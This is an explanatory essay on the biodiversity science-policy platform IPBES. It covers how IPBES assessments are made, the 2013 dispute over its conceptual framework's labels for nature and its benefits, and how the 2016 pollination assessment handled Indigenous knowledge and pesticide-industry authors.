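# IPBES and the Inclusion of Plural Knowledge Systems and Stakeholders in Global Assessment

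## What IPBES is and how its assessments are made

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is an international body that reports to governments on the state of nature and what people gain from it. Its main products are assessments, in which appointed experts critically synthesize existing evidence for decision makers. Ninety-four governments founded the platform in Panama City in April 2012, and any member state of the United Nations may join, according to IPBES's *Members and Observers*. By February 2026 it had 153 member states, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), and the United States had announced that it intended to withdraw. IPBES is not a UN body, but the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides its secretariat services, as PreventionWeb's *The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform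 on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services* explains.

IPBES is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the older body that assesses climate science for governments. IPBES copied many of the IPCC's arrangements but took on a wider task. Its founders wanted it to draw on natural science, the social sciences, and Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK), meaning the evolving knowledge, practices and beliefs about living things that Indigenous peoples and local communities hold. They also wanted it to involve stakeholders, the people and organisations that contribute to an assessment, use it or feel its effects. *The IPBES Conceptual Framework* (Díaz, Demissew and colleagues, 2015) presented this breadth as one of the two innovations in IPBES's work, along with the open and participatory way in which its members built the platform. For most of the platform's life,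 people have disputed whether the breadth makes an assessment better, or only harder to use and easier to dismiss.

### Why governments founded it

IPBES grew out of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an appraisal of the world's ecosystems that ran from 2001 to 2005. The assessment brought the term "ecosystem services" into general use and defined it as the benefits that people obtain from ecosystems. It had no permanent body behind it, and in January 2005 a conference in Paris proposed consultations on creating one. The obvious model was the IPCC. When governments agreed on a new platform at Busan, South Korea, in June 2010, the United Nations recorded the expectation that it would do for biodiversity much what the IPCC does for climate change.

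Progress in the five years in between was slow partly because biodiversity is a more national matter than the climate. Carbon dioxide warms every country wherever it is emitted, whereas forests stand on national territory. Pavan Sukhdev, an economist who was then president of the conservation group WWF, asked why China should take an interest in India's tigers, or India in China's pandas. Ehsan Masood, who reported the remark in Scientific American's *The Battle for the Soul of Biodiversity* (2018), also described a sharper worry about North and South. Rich countries had strong agribusiness lobbies, and if their scientists dominated the new network of experts, it might slow or weaken international agreements on genetically modified organisms and on sharing the profits from biodiversity.

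The worry had some basis, because participants from developing countries had complained in the IPCC's early years that it lacked scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Anne Larigauderie, who became IPBES's first executive secretary, told Mathers, a reporter for the news site SciDev.Net, that critics in developing countries had called the IPCC "science from the North". She said IPBES should learn from this.

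The South's support therefore came with two conditions. One was capacity building, meaning training and money to help poorer countries take part in assessments and use them. At a negotiating meeting in Nairobi in 2009, most delegates backed a new mechanism and stressed capacity building and equitable participation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–26 January 2013* (2013). *How IPBES works* (Montana, 2016) likewise calls capacity building a key early bargaining point in winning broad support. The other condition, according to Masood, was that natural scientists, especially those from rich countries, accept social scientists, humanities researchers and experts in Indigenous knowledge as equals. This is a journalist's reconstruction, but it fits the text that delegates adopted in Panama, which includes respect for the contribution of ILK among the platform's operating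 principles. If Masood is right, IPBES would not have been created without a commitment to plural knowledge. In 2016, however, Third World Network, a campaigning organisation based in the South, quoted a long-standing observer who found that delegations and scientists from developed countries still dominated.

### Functions and organs

The founding text, which IPBES (2020) has republished online, gives the platform four functions:

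- to assess existing knowledge about biodiversity and ecosystem services;
- to prompt others to produce new knowledge where policymakers lack it, without doing the research itself;
- to support policy by identifying useful tools and methods;
- to build capacity.

Assessment has always come first in practice. Montana noted early concern that the other three functions were short of money and institutional support.

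The governing body of IPBES is the Plenary, the meeting of member governments, which sets the work programme and budget, commissions assessments and approves their summaries. A Bureau of ten officers, two from each of the five UN regions, oversees administration between sessions. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which has 25 members, five from each region, is responsible for the scientific work. Its members select assessment authors, manage peer review and look for ways to include different knowledge systems. (A knowledge system is a body of knowledge together with the people, practices and institutions that produce, test and pass it on.) A small secretariat in Bonn runs daily operations, and technical support units, usually hosted by partner institutions, assist with particular assessments.

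According to guidance from IPBES (2017), the Panel's members sit for their personal expertise and do not represent a region, but only governments can nominate them and the Plenary elects them. IAP's *Scientific Excellence Sought in Nominations for IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel* (2025) invited the world's science academies to find candidates and advised anyone interested to approach a government's contact point. Governments are meant to balance the Panel by region, gender and discipline, but Montana judged in 2016 that they had not yet done so.

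### From request to approved summary

Producing an IPBES assessment is a long process, and the second global assessment of biodiversity is not due until 2028. The steps follow procedures that IPBES adopted in January 2015 and has since supplemented.

An assessment begins with a request, which governments may make directly or through an environmental treaty. Anyone else, including scientific unions, Indigenous organisations and companies, may only offer "inputs and suggestions", which the Plenary takes into account "as appropriate". The Panel and the Bureau rank the requests and suggestions.

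The next stage is scoping, in which a group of experts settles the questions, chapters, expertise needed and cost. For the second global assessment, governments approved the scoping process in 2023 and the resulting report in December 2024. The IPBES scoping text provides for five chapters and a summary of about 10,000 words, and for evidence from scientific literature, ILK and unpublished or semi-published reports in several languages. Because the finished report has to conform to the agreed terms, a group whose question is missing from the outline will struggle to get it in later. Organisations may nominate experts for the scoping team, but their nominees can fill no more than one fifth of the places.

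The same limit applies when the Panel picks the authors, so governments nominate most of them. Two or three co-chairs lead the whole report, coordinating lead authors run the chapters, and lead authors write the sections. An IPBES guide for authors puts the expected effort at 25 to 30 per cent of a co-chair's working time and 15 per cent of a lead author's, over several years. The workload also limits who can take part. *Stakeholder participation in IPBES* (2020) listed lack of time as the main barrier, followed by lack of pay for that time and lack of support from employers. Lead authors can also recruit contributing authors, who supply only a passage or a dataset and need no nomination.

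The second global assessment was due to hold its first author meeting in Paris in November 2025, and IPBES expected a first draft to be ready for open expert review in the first half of 2026. Review is the stage open to the most people. Reviewers select themselves by registering on the website, and authors must record a response to each comment, which IPBES publishes once the report is final. Reviewers have to write in English and in a set format, which excludes a fair number of the people whose knowledge IPBES says it wants. After this first review, authors revise the chapters and draft a summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. Governments and experts then review both together. The business and biodiversity assessment, which governments approved in February 2026, answered more than 6,000 comments.

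In the last step, governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, which signifies that the chapters give a comprehensive and balanced view. They "approve" the summary line by line and by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence. Authors sit on the podium to explain the science and to say whether a proposed rewording is compatible with it. Afterwards they edit the chapters to match the approved summary. According to the IPBES guide's section on approval, observers may attend these sessions but the media may not.

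Economists who observed the February 2026 session described it as painstaking. In *Summary of Key Themes and Observations from the IPBES12 Meeting*, Groom, Kontoleon and colleagues (2026) reported that delegates debated every word and phrase in key documents. A working group spent five days, including several evenings, on the business summary. At this stage, outsiders can watch and lobby but cannot take part in the decision.

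### Two meanings of inclusion

People who call IPBES inclusive, or complain that it is not, may be referring to who takes part or to what counts as evidence. More kinds of people propose topics, write, review and observe, and authors may base findings on more kinds of knowledge.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between widening participation and widening the evidence. Suppose IPBES commissions a chapter on mountain pastures and the Panel appoints a herder as a lead author. She spends three years summarising journal articles about grassland, because she has no references to cite for what she knows from her own work. The chapter has a new kind of author but relies on the same evidence as before. Now suppose instead that university ecologists write the whole chapter, but they use recordings in which herders describe fifty years of change in the grasses, and give these the same standing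 as satellite images. The chapter then draws on a wider range of evidence, but no herder has had any say in what the authors took from the recordings or how they interpreted them.

The 2015 procedures set out fairly full steps for nominating and selecting people, and included the "diversity of knowledge systems" among the criteria for an author team. They gave less detail on the use of evidence. Authors could use unpublished material and the products of indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) if they fully justified doing so and made the material available to reviewers, while peer-reviewed articles needed no special justification. The appendix on how to recognise and incorporate ILK contained only a title and the words "to be developed", and the detailed rules came later.

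Wider participation mostly requires time, travel, translation and patience, but wider evidence raises a harder problem, because somebody has to decide what to conclude when, for example, herders' observations conflict with satellite data.

### Judging an assessment

Scholars usually judge bodies like IPBES by their credibility, salience and legitimacy. Cash, Clark and colleagues drew these tests from cases such as water management in the United States and El Niño forecasting in southern Africa in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), and restated them in a much-cited 2003 article. Information is credible if its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient, or relevant in IPBES's terms, if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. The process is legitimate if the audience thinks it was fair and took account of their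 values, interests and circumstances. Because all three are judgements, ecologists can find a report credible while farmers find it illegitimate. IPBES's founders wrote all three tests into its operating principles.

Cash and colleagues argued that an assessment must reach some minimum on all three tests, and that strength in two will not make up for failure in the third. Their example of missing relevance was the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. It covered questions that the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. For missing legitimacy, they cited the complaints about the early IPCC.

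They also found that the tests can conflict, which matters more for IPBES. Including more participants can make a process fairer, but it can also reframe the issue so that some audiences no longer find the process useful, or make the science look political. Involving different groups at different stages may reduce the conflict. In the first US national assessment of climate change, regional stakeholder groups helped set the agenda, and a smaller group of experts then did the analysis. This approach is better suited to broadening participation than to broadening the evidence used, because the experts still decide what counts as evidence.

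Wider inclusion can affect the coherence of an assessment, which is the degree to which it uses shared concepts so that its findings can be compared and combined. IPBES had reason to worry about coherence from the start, because its first work programme called for at least nine separate reports, each with its own team of authors, whereas the IPCC produces three main reports and a synthesis in a cycle. The committee that manages each IPBES assessment must therefore keep it consistent with the others in concepts, indicators and treatment of ILK. Signs of lost coherence would include chapters that give one term different meanings, regional results that cannot be compared, or a summary that lists the claims of each knowledge system but draws no joint conclusion even where the evidence allows one. Díaz and colleagues conceded that categories cannot be fully aligned across knowledge systems, or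 even across disciplines.

Authority is the degree to which experts and governments accept findings as a basis for action, including findings they dislike. Unlike Cash's three tests, it concerns what people do with an assessment after judging it. Signs that authority was being lost would include governments deleting conclusions that the chapters support, officials and treaty bodies no longer using the reports, and leading researchers in the field publicly disowning them.

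Other signs are easy to misread. A government may leave IPBES for reasons unrelated to the findings. Hard bargaining over a summary can even be a good sign for IPBES, since delegates have little reason to spend a week on sentences they expect everyone to ignore. The December 2024 Plenary looked more worrying. Negotiations dragged, and several member states spoke of a "loss of trust", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024). But they were complaining about the process, so the problem was primarily one of legitimacy. The next Plenary, fourteen months later, also bargained for a week, then approved the business summary without further comment.

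## The conceptual framework of 2013: one diagram for several knowledge systems

The conceptual framework was meant to give the separate teams writing IPBES's reports the common terms they needed. IPBES defines such a framework as a short summary, in words or pictures, of how people and nature affect each other. Governments adopted one in December 2013, before the first assessment began. Because each box in the diagram needed a name, the people who drew it also had to decide how the names would show respect for several knowledge systems.

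Many of the scientists involved had used the framework of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. It divided ecosystem services into provisioning services such as food, regulating services such as flood control, cultural services, and supporting services such as nutrient cycling, on which the others depend. These scientists hoped to refine the categories rather than abandon them.

### From Paris to Antalya

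Informal workshops in Tokyo had discussed some ideas in 2011 and 2012, and in October 2012 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gathered 31 experts in Paris to write a first draft of the framework. Borie's doctoral thesis, *Between Nowhere and Everywhere* (2016), reconstructs the process from documents, interviews and observation of IPBES meetings. A committee drawn from DIVERSITAS, an international biodiversity research programme, had chosen the experts informally. It looked for a balance of disciplines and of North and South, but almost everyone it invited had a doctorate, and most worked in universities or research institutes. The experts "did not bake the cake fully" (International Union for Conservation of Nature [IUCN], 2013), leaving the draft unfinished because governments had not yet decided how to adopt a framework.

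Their diagram put institutions (the laws, property rights, customs and economic policies through which people manage nature) at the centre. Social scientists had argued for this on the grounds that knowledge of ecosystems does little good if nobody examines the policies that damage them, such as farm subsidies. Most veterans of the Millennium Assessment accepted the change as an improvement. The group deliberately left out intrinsic value, the worth that nature has whether or not anyone uses or appreciates it. One participant told Borie that people can engage with value only through human perception, so any value beyond that was of no practical use.

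The secretariat put the draft online from December 2012 to March 2013 and received 27 written comments. India welcomed the draft, and many governments did not respond. Critics from Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and New Zealand, among others, found it too utilitarian. Bolivia rejected it with the backing of several Latin American allies and submitted its own framework.

Bolivia's delegation objected that the Paris draft represented only the outlook of modern Western society, and that the idea of ecosystem services turned nature into a commodity. It wanted to build the framework on "living-well in balance and harmony with Mother Earth". In this view, which draws on Andean thought, Mother Earth is a living being with rights that parallel human rights. Bolivia had recognized those rights in a 2010 law. The proposal also owed a lot to the American academic Elinor Ostrom, known for her research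 on how communities manage shared resources. Diego Pacheco, the anthropologist who led the delegation, had studied with her. The Bolivians used her work to argue for many governing authorities at different levels, and for public bodies rather than private markets to deliver environmental goods.

Because the Plenary settles matters of substance by consensus, Bolivia could have blocked the framework. The newly elected Multidisciplinary Expert Panel had to find a version that Bolivia would accept, and convened a second workshop in Cape Town on 25 and 26 August 2013. Díaz and colleagues report that 28 experts attended, and Borie counts another 29 people from the Panel and the Bureau. Only three of the experts had been in Paris. Pacheco attended this time. The three people charged with representing ILK were an officer of the biodiversity convention, a researcher at Australia's national science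 agency and an officer of the United Nations University. Borie doubted that their views of nature differed much from those of the scientists around them, but this can't be judged from job titles alone, since an official may also belong to an Indigenous people.

Kai Chan of the University of British Columbia, who took part, described the discussions in CHANS Lab Views' *IPBES* (2013). Participants spent hours on what should stand in the middle of the diagram. The draft they had received beforehand moved institutions to the side, and some feared that moving them back would diminish nature. Chan argued forcefully that institutions belonged in the middle because they affect everything else, and his view prevailed. According to Borie, this placement also had some appeal as a compromise, because it could convey that all value systems, utilitarian or holistic, grow out of particular societies. A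 critic could also object that it gave humans and governments the main role.

Nobody found a similar solution to the dispute over "ecosystem services". Defenders of the term thought it neutral, since people do get things from nature. One of them asked Borie what nature's benefits were, if not ecosystem services. The Bolivians thought the term itself encouraged people to treat nature as merchandise. Mediators, including a UNESCO official, helped the two camps understand each other but could not get them to share a vocabulary, so the drafters printed both sets of terms, in different colours.

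The quarrel had died down by the time governments met in Antalya, Turkey. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 December 2013* (2013) described the framework as "not controversial". Delegates spent most of the week on the work programme and adopted the framework on the Friday. Bolivia now criticised the work programme, which in its view tended to treat biodiversity as part of the "green economy".

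Bolivia had gained a lot. "Mother Earth" appears in the boxes for nature and for a good life, and intrinsic value, which was absent from the Paris draft, has its own place. But "ecosystem goods and services" stayed in the diagram, and authors may still use market values alongside other kinds. Pacheco later co-authored the long article in which Díaz and colleagues explained the framework, so he evidently accepted the result.

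### The six elements and their links

The diagram has six boxes. "Nature" is the natural world, with an emphasis on living things. "Nature's benefits to people" covers everything people get from nature, including harm from pests and predators. Harm fits awkwardly under "benefits", a problem IPBES later eased by renaming the category "nature's contributions to people". "Anthropogenic assets" are things people have built, saved or learned, such as roads, money and knowledge, including ILK. "Direct drivers" affect nature physically and may be natural, like a volcanic eruption, or human, like pollution. "Institutions and governance systems and other indirect drivers" underlie the human direct drivers and include treaties, taboos, subsidies and population growth. "Good quality of life" is a fulfilled human life, as each society understands it.

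Numbered arrows connect the boxes. A society's idea of a good life shapes its institutions (arrow 1). Institutions give rise to direct drivers (arrow 2), which change nature (arrow 3) and therefore the benefits it supplies (arrow 4). Most benefits also require human assets; fish, for example, must be caught before they can be eaten. Arrows 5 to 7 represent this joint production and the influence of institutions on it. Arrow 8 runs from the benefits to people's quality of life, and institutions affect this link too because they determine who has access. Dotted arrows 9 and 10 mark effects on people that bypass nature's benefits, such as deaths in a tsunami or the shelter that a house provides. IPBES acknowledges these links but does not focus on them.

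Díaz and colleagues use sea fishing to show how the parts of the framework fit together. Several million vessels, supported by ports and factories, land about 80 million tons of fish a year. Campaigns promoting fish protein raise demand, while diesel subsidies and weak regulation encourage destructive methods. Stocks then fall, which in less developed countries hurts the poor and women most. People who catch less fish may hunt more wild animals for meat, which threatens primates in forests far from the coast. A fishing vessel counts as an asset when it brings in food and as part of a direct driver when it depletes the stock.

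An author who follows the diagram's arrows from a shrinking fish stock has to consider both the subsidy driving the decline and the people who lose their catch. Another team can follow the same steps in a report on farmland. This shared method is the framework's main contribution to coherence across assessments, and it owes much to the social scientists who insisted on including institutions.

### Three layers of labels

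Each box has a heading in black, meant to make sense to everyone. Under some of the headings are terms from western science in green and terms from other knowledge systems in blue. Under "nature", the green term is "biodiversity and ecosystems" and the blue terms are "Mother Earth" and "systems of life". Under "nature's benefits to people", the green term is "ecosystem goods and services" and the blue term is "nature's gifts". Under "good quality of life", the green term is "human wellbeing" and the blue terms are "living in harmony with nature" and "living-well in balance and harmony with Mother Earth".

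In the version of the diagram that Díaz and colleagues published, the other three boxes, for assets, institutions and drivers, have no such pairs. They have only general headings, in language that a social scientist would find familiar. The paired terms therefore cover nature, its benefits to people and good quality of life, but not the causes of change in nature or who makes decisions about it.

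The blue terms also have mixed origins. Japan proposed "living in harmony with nature" to the biodiversity convention, which adopted it as its vision. The Japanese original means a society in symbiosis with nature, which includes relationships that harm one party. A government that had already put the idea of "Mother Earth" into law brought the term into the diagram. Díaz and colleagues accept that the coloured terms are only illustrations and list others, including the Taoist "Heaven and Earth".

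Chan had doubts about the word "gifts". Critics disliked "services" partly because it suggests that nature acts for our sake, but "gifts", as CHANS Lab Views pointed out, suggests even more intention. Chan complained of "a certain tyranny of the minority" in the wording but was thrilled that the figure contained more than one metaphor.

### One river in two vocabularies

An example shows how useful the paired labels can be. Suppose a fishing people live beside a river they regard as an ancestor. They thank it for the first catch of the year and never fish one deep pool during the spawning season. The government then permits a hydroelectric dam upstream.

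| Box | In the terms of western science | In the terms of the fishing people |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Fish populations, water flow and floodplain habitat | A living ancestor |
| Nature's benefits to people | Food, clean water and cultural services | Gifts, for which people owe thanks |
| Anthropogenic assets | Boats, nets and knowledge of the fishery | Canoes, and stories that teach where and when to fish |
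| Institutions and other indirect drivers | Energy policy, fishing rights and a customary closed season | Duties to the river, including the ban on fishing the pool |
| Direct drivers | A dam that blocks migrating fish | An injury to the river |
| Good quality of life | Nutrition, income and cultural identity | Living in balance with the river, the ancestors and those not yet born |

Both columns can describe the same chain of events. An energy policy leads to a dam (arrow 2), the dam keeps fish from migrating (arrow 3), catches fall (arrow 4), and households lose both food and the fish they need for their ceremony (arrow 8). The ban on fishing the pool also fits both columns. A biologist would call the pool a spawning reserve and the fishers would speak of a duty, but both can report whether fish still gather there. An assessment team could compare the fishers' memories of past runs with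 the biologists' counts without first agreeing on what a river is.

Other parts of the fishers' account fit the diagram less well. IPBES later acknowledged that many Indigenous peoples and local communities see nature as inextricably linked to humans, yet the diagram puts the river in one box and the people's good life in another. The Pacific concepts of *vanua* and *whenua*, which Díaz and colleagues list under "nature", are also hard to fit in one box because they include living people, ancestors and deities as well as the land.

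A gift also calls for something in return, but no arrow in the diagram leads directly from people to the river. The ceremony of the first catch counts as an institution, which can affect the fish only by influencing what people do, whereas the fishers believe that the ceremony matters to the river itself. The diagram represents their claim that the dam wrongs the river even less well. The closest thing to it is an oval marked "intrinsic values", and Díaz and colleagues explain that the arrows do not involve these values because they are independent of human experience. A wrong to the river therefore has no effect on anything else in the diagram, although people's anger about it does have one.

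This could matter a great deal if the dam company offered the village a fish farm as compensation. Someone who counts ecosystem services might conclude that the farm makes up for much of the loss, but for the fishers nothing can replace an ancestor. The framework provides for relational values, which lie in people's relationships with nature and with each other and do not fit economic valuation. Authors could use them to record the fishers' objection, but only as a fact about what the fishers value. In its guidance, IPBES classes "living in balance with Mother Earth" among anthropocentric values, those centred on humans. Díaz and colleagues describe the same idea as cosmocentric, meaning that it gives the highest importance to nature or the universe.

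### The "Rosetta Stone" and its critics

*A Rosetta Stone for Nature's Benefits to People* (Díaz, Demissew and colleagues, 2015) compares the framework to the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in hieroglyphs, Demotic script and Greek. Scholars used the Greek to decipher the hieroglyphs. The framework's drafters had struggled to find a single word for each element that respected utilitarian, scientific and spiritual values. The breakthrough, in their account, was to let each knowledge system define the elements in its own categories. IPBES's founding chair, Abdul Hamid, repeated the comparison for a wider public in *A "Rosetta Stone" for Conducting Biodiversity Assessments* (2015). Borie and Pesche argue that the framework helped give IPBES a public identity as well as coordinate its work.

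The comparison with the Rosetta Stone overstates what the diagram does, because the texts on the stone are translations of one decree, whereas "biodiversity and ecosystems" and "Mother Earth" do not mean the same thing. Borie, in a chapter based on a 2015 article with Mike Hulme, argued that the colours make the two perspectives look commensurable and equivalent, although their supporters had failed to agree. On this reading, the drafters may have concealed the conflict. One expert Borie interviewed, who did not favour the Bolivian proposal, thought that attempts to use Mother Earth analytically ended up with the scientists' framework "with different words attached".

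Borie also criticised the colours for exaggerating the divide between science and ILK, as if each were a single block. This criticism is compatible with the complaint that the diagram makes the two look too alike. A single blue label can hide the variety among Andean, Pacific and Japanese ideas, and placing it beside a green one can hide how much each of them differs from ecology.

Soberón and Peterson (2015), two biologists at the University of Kansas, thought that IPBES had chosen the wrong thing to translate. In *Biodiversity Governance*, they argued that Mother Earth belongs to a worldview and is not knowledge that every culture shares. Different traditions often agree on matters of fact, such as which plants heal, but worldviews are much harder to bridge. In the river example, the parties could compare what they knew about spawning fish far more easily than what they believed about ancestors.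 Yet the diagram's labels come mostly from worldviews. Soberón and Peterson admitted that many Indigenous traditions unite the factual and the spiritual so closely that separating them may be a mistake. They preferred to leave such work to local institutions and keep IPBES at the global scale, where it had good data and manageable negotiations.

Díaz and colleagues had conceded much of this in advance. They admitted that full alignment of the categories is "unattainable", called the sharp line between green and blue largely a working device, and accepted that the two sides overlap. In their defence, they argued that people can work together without agreeing on everything. A gift and a service may be far apart philosophically, but the Rosetta Stone article points out that both terms concern the good and bad things that societies obtain from nature, usually through institutions. This common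 ground is enough for an ecologist and a herder to discuss the same problem, even if they disagree about its causes and what to do.

This is a good answer to the charge of false equivalence if authors use the headings to sort evidence and do not assume that everything in a box means the same thing. It is less convincing on the balance between the two vocabularies, because the arrows still determine which relationships an assessment traces, and they suit the dam engineer better than the fishers.

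The diagram also cannot settle what to conclude when two knowledge systems contradict each other. Díaz and colleagues turned to the multiple evidence base for that, a method that sets knowledge systems side by side and validates each by its own standards. They acknowledged that producing knowledge together in this way was fairly common in local projects but still rare at the regional and global scales at which IPBES would work.

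## The pollination assessment of 2016: Indigenous knowledge and industry scientists in the first test

IPBES first tried to combine knowledge systems at the global scale in its assessment of pollinators, pollination and food production. Governments chose the subject in December 2013, at the Antalya meeting that also adopted the conceptual framework. It was a convenient choice because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had already run projects on pollination and knew many of the experts. It was also contentious, because beekeepers and pesticide makers had argued for years over whether neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, were killing bees.

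### What the assessment found

The authors had to establish how much food production depends on animal pollinators, how those animals are faring, what threatens them and which responses work. They took about two years and drew on some 3,000 scientific publications, according to IPBES. REF, the UK's national review of university research, counts 74 experts, while Future Earth's *Bees in decline* counts 77. Governments approved the 28-page summary for policymakers in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016. Scientific American described the full report as 800 pages long, but the six chapters of the published volume end before page 479, where the annexes begin. The last chapter is *Responses to risks and opportunities associated with pollinators and pollination* by Dicks, Viana and colleagues.

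More than three quarters of the leading food crops depend at least partly on animal pollination for yield or quality, as Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues reported in *Summary for policymakers of the assessment report of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2016). These crops make up 35 per cent of world crop production by volume. Most of them would still yield something without pollinators, so only 5 to 8 per cent of production is directly due to pollinators.

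Wild pollinators had declined in north-western Europe and North America. Data for Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania were too limited for any general statement, although researchers had recorded local declines. The number of managed honey bee hives had risen worldwide over fifty years, despite losses in some European countries and North America. The assessment listed many threats, including changes in land use, intensive farming, pesticides, disease and climate change, but long-term declines could rarely be tied to any one of them.

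The assessment's conclusions on pesticides were cautious. Laboratory experiments had clearly shown that neonicotinoids can kill or impair bees, but field studies were few and their results conflicted. A recent field study in Sweden had found that neonicotinoids harmed wild bees at the doses they encounter on farms, but the evidence on honey bee colonies was mixed. IPBES authors give each main finding a confidence label based on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence, and they labelled the effect on honey bee colonies "unresolved".

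### A workshop in Panama City and a chapter of its own

The outline that governments approved in 2013 gave ILK a narrow role. One chapter was to cover "non-economic valuation", with emphasis on the experience of Indigenous and local communities, along with ways of managing pollinator decline that suited different knowledge systems. This remit did not include asking ILK holders whether pollinators were declining.

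In June 2014 four researchers met at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris to work out how to fill the chapter. Two were Indigenous scientists: Edgar Perez, who is of Mayan descent, and Phil Lyver, who is Māori. According to *Biocultural approaches to pollinator conservation*, they decided to begin with a dialogue workshop, a meeting at which ILK holders and experts discuss an assessment's questions or drafts with its authors. The Guna people hosted the workshop in Panama City at the start of December. Lyver recalled in Future Earth's *Mātauranga* that participants spent a long time at the opening learning who was present, which scientists don't normally do at their meetings. According to IPBES's *Indigenous and local knowledge about pollination and pollinators associated with food production*, the workshop was also a trial of procedures for later assessments.

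Scientists had defined the question as one about pollination, but ILK holders answered a broader one about bees, honey, forests and the duties that go with them. One Guna speaker explained that his people do not see pollination as a separate theme, because trees, rivers, the wind and human beings all take part in it. The workshop report contains seven case studies from six countries. *A short analysis of two IBPES reports* (Bourdeix, 2017) notes that the chapters on Indonesia, Kenya and France do not explicitly discuss how people understand plant reproduction.

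The resulting chapter is *Biocultural diversity, pollinators and their socio-cultural values* by Hill, Kwapong and colleagues. "Biocultural diversity" means the variety of living things and of human cultures, and the links between the two. The authors based their first draft on a literature search and organised it by continent. After the workshop they rearranged it under new headings, with advice from ILK experts and knowledge holders who attended the second author meeting. A label marks which of the chapter's 26 case examples rest on direct contact with ILK holders, but three of the four stages of the work were literature reviews.

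The chapter reports that the Kawaiwete of the southern Amazon have names for 37 species of stingless bee, and can identify 28 trees the bees nest in and 19 plants they like to feed on. In 1977 and 1978 the Kayapo, also in Brazil, collected stingless bees with entomologists. The Kayapo recognised 56 species in the collection and the entomologists recognised 66, of which 11 were new to science. In New Zealand, the Tūhoe Tuawhenua, working with scientists, found that their medicinal plants take up the pesticide 1080, with unknown effects.

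The Kayapo study was almost forty years old and already in print, so the chapter only brought it to a new audience. It's still a good example of people from two knowledge systems describing the same insects and each group learning something. The New Zealand finding came from people who had a reason to test plants that a pesticide regulator might never have thought of.

### What a separate chapter kept apart

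Because Hill and colleagues had their own chapter, they could recruit suitable authors, choose their own methods and write about spirits, kinship and taboos without first justifying these topics to co-authors from fields such as toxicology. The separate chapter also gave ILK an advocate at the last stage, because Hill was one of the ten people who drafted the summary. One of the summary's 23 key messages is entirely about practices based on ILK, such as tending nest trees and using flowering as a signal to plant.

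But the arrangement kept ILK away from much of the assessment. *Biocultural approaches to pollinator conservation* acknowledges that ILK went "mostly in one chapter, focused on socio-cultural values", although the knowledge itself was much broader. The summary's references, which link each finding to its supporting chapter, show the same pattern. The section on the status and trends of pollinators cites only chapters 2 and 3, not the ILK chapter, while the table of possible responses cites the ILK chapter repeatedly. IPBES had used ILK to explain why pollinators matter and how to help them, but hardly at all to find out what was happening to them.

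This was a missed opportunity, because the regions without data on wild pollinators were largely the regions where the ILK holders lived. A Kawaiwete honey hunter who notices that one of the 37 kinds of bee no longer nests nearby has the kind of information that chapter 3, on trends, had too little of. Scattered reports like this could not have supported a claim about a whole continent. The ILK chapter does include a section on people's experiences of decline, but its findings could have appeared beside the surveys in chapter 3, where readers would look for trends. IPBES later tried to spread ILK across all the chapters of its Global Assessment.

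Hill and colleagues acknowledged that they had been able to interact with "only a very few" of the world's Indigenous and local peoples, and they regretted having reduced rich stories to categories. Some years later, several of the assessment's authors took the results back to contributors at Hin Lad Nai, a Karen village in Thailand. According to SwedBio's *Reflecting on the IPBES pollination assessment in dialogue across knowledge systems*, 52 people from 19 countries discussed the findings there while Karen elders led them through the forest and fields.

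### Lead authors from the pesticide industry

Future Earth, a research network whose predecessor helped to start IPBES, praised the assessment for including knowledge from Indigenous people, industries and farmers. Industry's involvement had already caused trouble. When IPBES announced the first 62 experts in 2014, two of them worked for pesticide makers, one for Syngenta and one for Bayer. IPBES's *Pollination assessment experts* lists Christian Maus of Bayer Crop Science as a lead author nominated by CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association. As a lead author, he had a say in how to weigh studies against one another.

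That December, Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs (2014) objected in the journal Nature. Their piece, *Publishing*, called for rules on who may write biodiversity reports. IPBES's executive secretary, Larigauderie, replied in the same journal on 15 January 2015 with *Pollinator assessment* (2015). The Plenary was meeting that week and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Under it, experts declare any interest that could impair their objectivity, and a committee reviews the declarations. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, meaning a strongly held view, which IPBES can offset by choosing authors who disagree. The pollination authors were already at work by then. Conflicts of interest were still on the agenda when French experts from the IPCC and IPBES met in 2016, according to FRB (2019), France's foundation for research on biodiversity.

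Two people out of 62 could not have controlled the report, and Maus was not among the ten who drafted the summary. Even a few people can matter, though, if they write the passages on their employers' products. In a 2021 article, summarised in EGCE's *The first version of the IPBES report in question*, Gérard Arnold examined the first draft of the section on how pesticides harm bees. He found its review of the literature incomplete and biased in ways that played down the risks, especially those of neonicotinoids. Outside reviewers then got part of it corrected. The published version includes, for instance, the point that exposure can make bees worse at pollinating. Some other points that Arnold considered important were left unchanged.

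A slant in the draft does not prove that company employees caused it, and there were other reasons for the final report's caution. French campaigners had hoped that the report would support tighter control of neonicotinoids, which France's parliament was then debating. FRB's *Climat et biodiversité* (2019) recounts that the result surprised and sometimes disappointed them. FRB's explanation was that the report's authors refused to go beyond established facts and wanted to give non-binding advice that any country could apply.

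In September 2014 the task force on ILK invited beekeepers and their organisations to submit projects and literature (IISD 2014). They could supply material for others to assess, whereas the Bayer employee was one of the assessors. Not all beekeepers counted as ILK holders. Hill and colleagues classed urban beekeepers as "communities of interest" rather than local communities.

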